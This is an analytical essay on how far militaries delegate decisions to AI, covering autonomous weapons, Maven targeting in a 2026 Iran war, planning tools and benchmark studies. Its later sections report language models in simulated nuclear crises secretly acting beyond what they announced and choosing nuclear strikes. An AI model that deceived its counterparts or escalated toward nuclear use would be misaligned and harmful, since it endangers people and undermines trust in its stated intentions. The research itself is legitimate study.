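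### Why rivals agreed at the top

The United States and China have stated a common limit on nuclear launch, but more than a decade of talks has produced no binding limit on autonomous weapons. This contrast supports the view that governments can keep the highest decisions even when they compete hard at lower levels of command.

An agreement between the United States and China is more informative than votes at the UN, because each country would have to trust the other. The UN votes appear to point the other way, since the nuclear resolution won only 118. Klare reports that the broader resolution on military AI passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records similar support for action on weapons. But most states that vote for such resolutions have no nuclear weapons and little prospect of leading in military AI,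 so they give up little by supporting them.

Even so, the two presidents gave up very little. There is no sign that either wanted a machine to make the choice, and a false alarm could have destroyed both countries. The agreement shows that rivals can state the same limit when it matches what each already wants. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep to a limit if they thought breaking it might win a war. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly describes rivalry and uneven commitments as constraints on what resolution 80/23 can achieve.

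The nuclear rules also cover only a small part of strategy. None of the rules in the table would prevent a cabinet from following a machine's advice on whether to start a conventional war, bomb a port in a third country or accept a ceasefire.

Nuclear command is also linked to other software. JADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces' sensors and computers. In 2020, John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nuclear command "has to inform JADC2 and JADC2 has to inform" nuclear command, according to Common Dreams. If so, AI that sorts reports for conventional forces could affect what a president sees in a nuclear crisis, even though no machine has authority to launch.

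### Forbidding the recommendation

A rule could restrict AI advice directly. Price, Walker and Wiley proposed forbidding AI even to recommend a strategic attack. Most existing rules only require a human to be formally in the loop, while this proposal also limits what the machine may do when a human is there. It conflicts with the strategic centaur, because Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox want machines to advise on whether to start a conflict.

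A ban on software recommending attacks would be difficult to write. Software that complied could still report that the country will lose 80% of its missiles unless it launches them within ten minutes, and most leaders would take that as a recommendation to launch. If the ban also covered such forecasts, leaders would lose warnings they want, so they would probably reject or ignore it.

A narrower rule might require the software to show how reliable its data are and to include at least one option other than attack, such as calling the other government. Neither machine suggested such a call in the story by Price and colleagues. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, favoured "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop machines from widening a conflict by themselves. These tripwires would not stop leaders from following a machine's bad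 advice.

### Checking a promise about software

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can count warheads, but software gives them much less to look at. The same computer can run a program that waits for human approval and, after an update, one that does not. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the code and command posts that nuclear states guard most closely. They would also have to trust that nobody changed the program after they left. Resolution 80/23 asks for far less, urging states to report their policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each state decides how much to reveal.

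Inspections could be useful even if they miss many cheats, as an example with invented figures illustrates. In the strategic version of the delegation game, a state does better to keep people in charge unless it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to have delegated. Suppose it initially puts that likelihood at 60%, and inspectors correctly clear an honest rival 95% of the time. If they would catch a cheat only 30% of the time, a clean report lowers the state's estimate to about 53%, and it still has reason to delegate. If they would catch a cheat 60% of the time, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 39%, and the state does better to keep people in charge.

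Inspections would be easier if governments built the limit into equipment and routine as well as code. Inspectors can see that a launch circuit closes only when two officers turn their keys, and they can watch an exercise to check whether people take part. But they cannot see whether those officers, or the president who gives the order, are simply doing what a machine advised. A promise not to let machines recommend an attack would be even harder to verify, because breaking it takes only a few words on a screen in a room closed to foreign inspectors.

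## Which levels of command machines have reached so far

Since 1980, some weapons have fired without waiting for human approval, but there is no public evidence that a machine has ever run a campaign or started a war by itself. This order broadly fits the tactical-first claim. Since about 2024, however, headquarters have quickly adopted software that recommends targets and drafts plans, and some of it has reached staffs that advise heads of government.

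### Guns and drones that act by themselves

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. The US Navy first installed it in 1980. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can by itself search for threats, evaluate and track them, fire, and check whether it has destroyed them. A ship's officers decide when to switch on the automatic mode and the crew can stop it, which makes Phalanx a tactical weapon with a human on the loop.

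The US Army later put the same gun on land, in a system called C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets and mortar bombs. According to a Pentagon evaluation, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the system began with an urgent request from the coalition's headquarters in Iraq in June 2004. The gun reached a base there 11 months later. The US Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes a human operator certifying the target, perhaps because friendly aircraft often fly over bases. The land version therefore had a human in the loop, although the ship's version had been able to work without one for 25 years.

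Most early autonomous weapons were air defences like these. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) also covers other tactical systems: those that protect tanks from incoming projectiles, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions, and loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find something to attack.

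In Ukraine, drones with some autonomy attack vehicles and people. Typically the pilot picks a target on the video feed and software locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone finishes the attack alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, during which nobody can call the drone back, even if a civilian walks into view. Because a person chose the target, this is closer to having a human in the loop than out of it. With the Russian V2U, the human is out of the loop if the drone also chooses its own targets, as the Ukrainian description of it as autonomous implies.

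Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. If her estimate is even roughly right, an army has a strong reason to use such software whatever it thinks about autonomy. Neither side publishes how many of its attacks end without a link to an operator, so outsiders can't tell how common such attacks have become.

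Machines still make only a small share of tactical decisions. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States plans to set up a command for autonomous and robotic systems in late 2027, 47 years after Phalanx first went to sea.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The best-documented system at the operational level is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir built the present platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes most of the steps between a sensor and a strike:

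1. The platform takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes on the user's screen.
3. Analysts check the software's labels.
4. The platform shows the targets on a single map, along with friendly forces and civilian populations.
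5. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking into account the time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
7. Sensors record the result, and the user checks what the strike achieved.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Language models have widened its role. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Klare reports that commanders can now ask for lists of, for example, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. A former technology chief of Maven said that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

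A person formally decides at the third and sixth steps, so Maven is a recommendation system with a human in the loop. Its level of command depends on the task. Matching one aircraft to one launcher is tactical, while ranking hundreds of targets across a country, and re-ranking them after each day's damage reports, is operational. A commander who accepts the ranking also accepts much of the next day's campaign plan.

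### What Maven did in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Most published figures on its scale come from the American government.

| Period | Reported total | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 targets | Bloomberg, 5 March |
| Until about 11 March | More than 5,500 targets | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |
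| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets | White House, 8 April |
| First 38 days | More than 13,500 strikes | Cooper's statement to Congress, 19 May |

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the first figure, and DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* gives the second. Klare gives the White House count, and the last figure is from Cooper (2026), *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*. The two totals for the 38 days are compatible because some targets need more than one strike. They average roughly 350 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 targets a day that CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimated in March.

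There is good evidence that American forces used Maven throughout. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said they used it for strike missions "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense, which quotes him in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, also obtained figures showing that monthly use on classified networks rose by 89% during the campaign. At its peak, the system processed about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models work with) in a day. By Breaking Defense's comparison, that is as much as 80,000 very heavy civilian users of AI.

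Maven's effect on the campaign is much less clear. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on the system's performance. CSIS's account of Maven describes 1,000 targets in a day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that pace is beyond what humans could achieve alone. But Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If so, American forces managed about half as much then without Maven, though with far larger staffs.

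Central Command also had long-standing work on Iranian targets when the war began, so on the first day Maven probably did more to match known targets with weapons than to find new ones. (Old target files can be dangerous too, since one of that day's strikes hit a school in Minab that had once been part of a military base.) Finding new targets quickly would have mattered more later, when Iran was moving its remaining launchers.

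People also coordinated the defence above the tactical level. Cooper told Congress that a combined air-defence network had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. Some weapons in such a network can fire automatically, but a cell of officers in Qatar, most from partner countries, linked the national defences at the operational level.

### Planning tools and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

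In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype that uses language models for military planning. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software to summarise information, draft operations plans and orders, play out courses of action in automated wargames, and compare their advantages and risks. The unit expected the first users to apply it to campaign development, allocating resources across a theatre, and "strategic assessment". Commanders would still choose the plan, so Thunderforge is a tool for analysis and recommendation at the operational level, even if some of its assessments bear on strategy.

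Indo-Pacific Command planned to use its work on Thunderforge in the 2025 round of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that this would be the exercise's first use of online AI tools. An exercise is very different from planning a real war, and far less is public about Thunderforge than about Maven. Other operational work seems to have changed less. CSET suggests that AI could speed up ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties as much as it has sped up targeting, but does not claim that it has already done so.

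The Pentagon's leaders want AI to spread through all of this work. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). One of the seven projects the memorandum sets up, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers both the operational and the tactical level. The memorandum also requires the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

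Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk, so subordinates can learn from the sentence which mistake their superiors will forgive, but not which would do more harm.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously, which would mean they still only make recommendations. With Maven, somebody usually has to look at the map or ask a question. An agent that scans all the time also decides when something needs a commander's attention, a judgement that officers on watch used to make.

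An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were deploying agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official, who did not work on Agent Network, acknowledged that governing all of the agents would be nearly impossible.

Much more of the Pentagon's AI use is ordinary office work. Its GenAI.mil website opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, the department had about 80,000 AI users at that time and 1.5 million by June 2026. By September the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) lists planning, policy, logistics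 and administration among the uses of the ChatGPT version. These figures show how quickly AI has spread but not how many decisions it makes, because a clerk who uses it to shorten an email counts as much as a planner who uses it to compare invasion routes.

### Maven in NATO

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported in April that Allied Command Operations would start using it within 30 days. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* cites a NATO press release of 30 June. Military Strategy Magazine dates the announcement to August, probably because NATO Joint Warfare Centre posted *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) on 12 August.

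Full operational capability means that the software met NATO's requirements and may run on its classified network, not that every headquarters relies on it. In March 2026 a NATO admiral had told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in late November that generals and admirals supported it while many officers of his rank preferred to keep using PowerPoint. If competition forces armed forces to adopt AI, it does so slowly enough that colonels can resist the change for more than a year.

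In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, David's chief of AI, argues that machines have to communicate directly with one another in land warfare, and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the outcome if the fight goes badly. That would put a human on the loop rather than in it, across a whole land battle rather than in one engagement. This is an aspiration that goes further than NATO's published description of Maven, but Lubecke is building the system, and his view closely resembles what Scharre and Payne predicted.

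### China's virtual commander

Chinese researchers have given a machine a higher position than any of these systems has, though only in simulations. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, had built an AI commander for large computer wargames. The team described it in a Chinese journal, *Command Control & Simulation*. These wargames need someone to play the most senior commander, and real senior commanders are rarely free, so the software took that role and made decisions without human intervention. The researchers also limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does.

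The virtual commander would sit at the operational level in the table of levels and degrees, with the human out of the loop, but its orders moved only simulated forces. China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, which insists on commanding them. The newspaper reported that this was why the software was confined to the laboratory. The experiment therefore shows technical interest in machine command but is not evidence that China intends to delegate command in war.

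Chinese work on planning tools resembles the American programmes more closely. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Their comparison does not show that the assessments were any good. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts. Many of the experts worried that China's armed forces lacked the data, networks and testing that military AI needs, and were unsure how far to trust it.

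China keeps mostly secret which AI systems its military headquarters use. University teams that want funding have reason to make their results sound close to deployment, and newspapers have reason to repeat those claims. Any claim that China is ahead of or behind the United States in delegating command to machines therefore rests on weak evidence.

### Presidents and nuclear commands

Little is publicly known about AI advice to national leaders on war. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion in his work, and drew criticism for it. His office said he did not give them sensitive information. This was not advice about whether to go to war. There is no public account of whether Donald Trump consulted AI when he decided to attack Iran, so nobody outside the government can say whether it influenced him.

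AI more plausibly influences leaders through their staffs. CSIS lists the Joint Staff, which supports the president's chief military adviser, among Maven's users. Cooper told Congress that Central Command provides the president and the secretary of war "with a range of options". If staff use Maven to prepare those options, AI has influenced the president's choices, even if the president never sees the software. That would be indirect strategic analysis or recommendation, and the adviser presenting the options may not know which parts came from a machine.

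Project Grant, one of the seven projects in the Pentagon's strategy, also concerns strategy directly. It is supposed to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean software that predicts how a rival will react to a military move, but the memorandum gives no further detail.

For nuclear commands, the evidence is mainly statements of intent. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI should help leaders by speeding up analysis but must never make the decisions itself. His remarks imply that the command wanted AI to help process the information that leads up to a launch decision, but they do not establish which systems it had already installed. Journalists can examine the wreckage of an intercepted drone, but not software that sorts missile warnings inside a guarded building.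 The lack of known cases in nuclear command is therefore much weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for drones.

### How well the dates fit the claim

The table gives the main systems in order of level. For Maven and the drones, the dates are approximate because their functions arrived gradually.

| System and date | Task | Who formally decides | Level and degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, 1980 | Destroy missiles near a ship | Officers switch on the automatic mode | Tactical, human on the loop |
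| C-RAM gun, 2005 | Destroy rockets and mortar bombs | An operator certifies the target | Tactical, human in the loop |
| Ukrainian and Russian drones, by 2025 | Finish an attack after losing the link | The pilot picks the target | Tactical, human in the loop until the link fails |
| V2U, 2025 | Attack autonomously | Nobody after launch, if the Ukrainian description is right | Tactical, human out of the loop |
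| Maven, video analysis from 2017 and strike options by 2024 | Detect and rank targets, match weapons | A user orders the strike | Operational and tactical, recommendation |
| Thunderforge, 2025 | Draft and compare plans | The commander | Operational, recommendation |
| Agent Network, 2026 | Scan for developments and offer options | The commander | Operational and tactical, recommendation |
| Chinese virtual commander, 2024 | Command simulated forces | The software | Operational, human out of the loop in simulation only |
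| Advice to leaders, dates unknown | Prepare options | The head of government | Strategic, probably analysis and recommendation |

The dates support the claim that machines first acted without human approval at the tactical level. Phalanx could do this in 1980 and the Israeli Harpy by the early 1990s, but no system is confirmed to do it in a real operational headquarters. The main exception is at the strategic level, where the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation in the 1980s, only a few years after Phalanx went to sea.

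If officers in the Iran war accepted Maven's rankings without being able to assess them, delegation had also reached the operational level by 2026. That would still be more than four decades after Phalanx, so the claim that delegation started at the tactical level would hold. But the tactical level may not be the first to delegate fully. An American headquarters may already use AI on every target list, while most infantry platoons still choose targets with binoculars and a radio.

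The evidence that rivalry drove these steps varies by case. The speed of enemy weapons explains the automation of defensive guns well enough. But the fighters who shelled American bases in Iraq had mortars, not AI, so the Army was not trying to match a rival's machines. Maven also began with a backlog of video from wars against militants. Those two cases fit the argument that the need for speed favors automation, but not the stronger argument that each side automates because the other has.

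Ukraine provides much better evidence for the stronger argument, because jamming by one side gives the other a reason to build drones that don't need a link. In headquarters, rivalry with China and Russia is clearest in who received the tools first. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge's first prototypes would go to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which face those two countries. In his memorandum, Hegseth calls military AI a race, and Lubecke justifies NATO's Maven as a way to close a gap with hostile armies that have more recent combat experience. Annett and Giordano argue that such competition can also make an institution less tolerant of careful evaluation.

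Each side also watches the other. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the American military is extending generative AI from less secret work into more sensitive operations, and they link this to its emphasis on fast deployment. Whether or not the tools work, Chinese officers who read that have a new reason to hurry.

However, some of AI's spread inside the Pentagon can be explained without foreign competition. Michael attributed the jump in AI users mainly to giving people a tool they could find and removing confusing rules. The January memorandum ties future funding to how much people use AI systems, and it threatens the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine command could use Maven by October 2026. An officer in one of those commands who wants to keep an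 exercise funded would have good reason to use Maven even if China had no military AI.

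## How well AI performs at strategic decisions

Armed forces have the strongest case for delegating a decision to AI where AI makes that decision well. In published tests, AI has matched or beaten officers at some tactical planning. It does less well at working out an operational problem, mainly because it leaves things out. In simulated strategic crises, its choices vary widely with the wording of the question, and nobody has shown that they are good.

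### Matching weapons to targets

The US Air Force has compared AI with its own battle managers in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers build software alongside the officers who would use it. The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

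In DASH 2, that July, six company teams and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making the AI about 400 times faster per plan. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI's plans would work. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's measured account with an enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier.

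The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check them all. In practice the officer would look only at the few the software ranked highest, and would therefore depend on its ranking.

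DASH 3, later in the 2025 series, set a harder task. American, Canadian and British officers and the software had to plan whole sequences of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling, cyber support and attacks on air defences that it would need. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official results. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were usable. (Henley also quotes a time saving of "up to 90%", which would leave nearly two minutes.)

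The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and Henley gives no figures for the others. Henley also does not say who judged the plans or by what standard, which matters because officers apparently failed at half of their own work. People had to add the effects of weather by hand. One participant described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. The organisers saw no hallucinations, whereas planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

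Despite these reservations, DASH is good evidence that software can do this kind of work quickly and at least as well as people. But officers supplied the commander's intent, and the software did not have to consider whether the attack served the purpose of the war.

### Working out what the problem is

At the operational level, planning begins with mission analysis. Before drafting courses of action, the staff reads its orders, the intelligence and the legal advice to work out what it has to achieve, what limits apply and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on this first step. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some unconfirmed or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, which another AI model used to grade the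 briefs the tested models produced.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. The models did much better at repeating facts than at drawing conclusions from them.

| What the brief had to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| State something found in a single document | 58% |
| Combine facts from several documents | 49% |
| Infer a judgement that no document states | 33% |

In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba from their government. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weak points in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although it had all the facts it needed. About 60% of the failures were plain omissions like this, which are hard to notice because nothing in the brief is wrong.

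The models were good at stating limits on the operation (72%) but poor at identifying the information a commander would need (31%) and the decisions that lay ahead (38%). Each brief contained three to five mistakes from a list the experts drew up. One such mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which in a real crisis could lead a government to attack over something that never happened. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

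No officers wrote briefs for comparison, because a brief takes a planning team a week or more. The score of 62% might be better or worse than a good staff's. The grading standard is also uncertain, since four experienced planners who graded a sample of 190 items split two against two on 26. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project. The low score for inference, a third, fits Hunter and Bowen's argument that machines cannot do abduction, but it is well above zero and the human score is unknown.

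There is less evidence about the later steps. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that would cover the whole planning process, from mission analysis through wargaming to the choice of a course of action, but does not test a working system. Park, who works at South Korea's defence ministry, and his colleagues note that secrecy keeps public evaluations of complete systems rare. DASH and MA-Bench each measure one part of the process, and a system that does well on each part may still produce a poor plan.

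### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne published one of the most detailed public tests of AI as a strategist. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to the fear of a nuclear first strike.

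On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 actions that Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

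| Type of action | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | Symbolic gesture, withdrawal, surrender |
| Return to the starting positions | 1 | |
| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | Protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals, threats and limited use | 5 | Moving weapons forward, one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Several strikes, threat to destroy cities |
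| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

Payne could measure deception because the models' announcements were separate from their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall. It went further than it had announced at both low and high levels, and its opponents trusted it less.

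The models' success depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. These figures leave out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | All games won | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 promised restraint and showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it back. With a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 on the escalation scale (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning). In one game, it held back for most of 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an all-out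 nuclear attack.

The deadline may not explain all of this change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. According to one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, defeat would destroy the regime, and "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in those games was partly doing what its instructions suggested. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

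No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### What the 95% figure means

Summaries of Payne's study differ on whether nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games or only threatened, because the paper gives that figure for both. In 95% of the games, both sides went at least as far as a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also writes that 95% of the games "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side chose an action scored at 450 or more.

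The 95% figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. The one game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. However, two actions above 450, the threat to destroy cities (850) and the final warning (950), do not involve firing a weapon. A game would count as nuclear use even if one of those threats was its only step above 450, so a side used a nuclear weapon in at most 95% of the games.

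All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice.

### The same model in different tests

In an earlier study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Results from later tests are less uniform. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. Each question stood alone and offered fixed options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, but actual use in less than 2%.

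*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to the only nuclear power in a board game. It was the last round, a launch would guarantee victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in nearly every condition, including when they were already winning.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

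| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | Reached 450 or more in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but with defeat approaching | Reached 450 or more in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

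These results are consistent with one another, because the situations differ and a sensible adviser's answer should depend on the situation. But a defence ministry that ran only one of the tests could conclude that GPT-5.2 was very cautious or very dangerous, depending on which one.

Some of the variation is harder to defend. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. The enemy's intentions and the balance of forces were the same in both cases, so the difference cannot reflect a better reading of the crisis.

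### Comparisons with people

Human advisers are inconsistent too, so AI's performance should be compared with theirs. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now several generations old, could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

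The more recent *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with students instead of experts. Groups of students at American universities had played four simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic, and six models then received the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was about the same as random guessing, which would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time because each choice had three to six options.

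Solopova and colleagues measured how closely the models agreed with the students, who may have chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that the models did worse. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation is not unique to AI. A fair comparison would need experienced officials to face the same crises as current models, and a way to judge who did better.

### Winning a game and serving a state

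There is no agreed way to judge how well AI makes strategic decisions. Payne's simulation produces a winner, but winning it is not the same as serving a country's interests. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. Both armies suffer losses, but civilian deaths don't lower the score. A model that plays well by these rules will therefore tend to look hawkish.

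In the one game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and one side lost about a tenth of the territory that would have ended the game. The result was indecisive under the rules, but it may well have been the best of all 21 games for the people living in the two countries.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a disputed province is worth 10 to a state and a nuclear war is worth −1,000. A bold strategy wins the province 75% of the time but has a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war, so its expected value is 7.5 − 20 = −12.5. A cautious strategy wins 40% of the time and never causes a nuclear war, so its expected value is 4. The bold strategy would rank higher by win rate, but the state should prefer it only if its risk of nuclear war were below 0.35%. A set of 21 games is too small to measure a risk that low.

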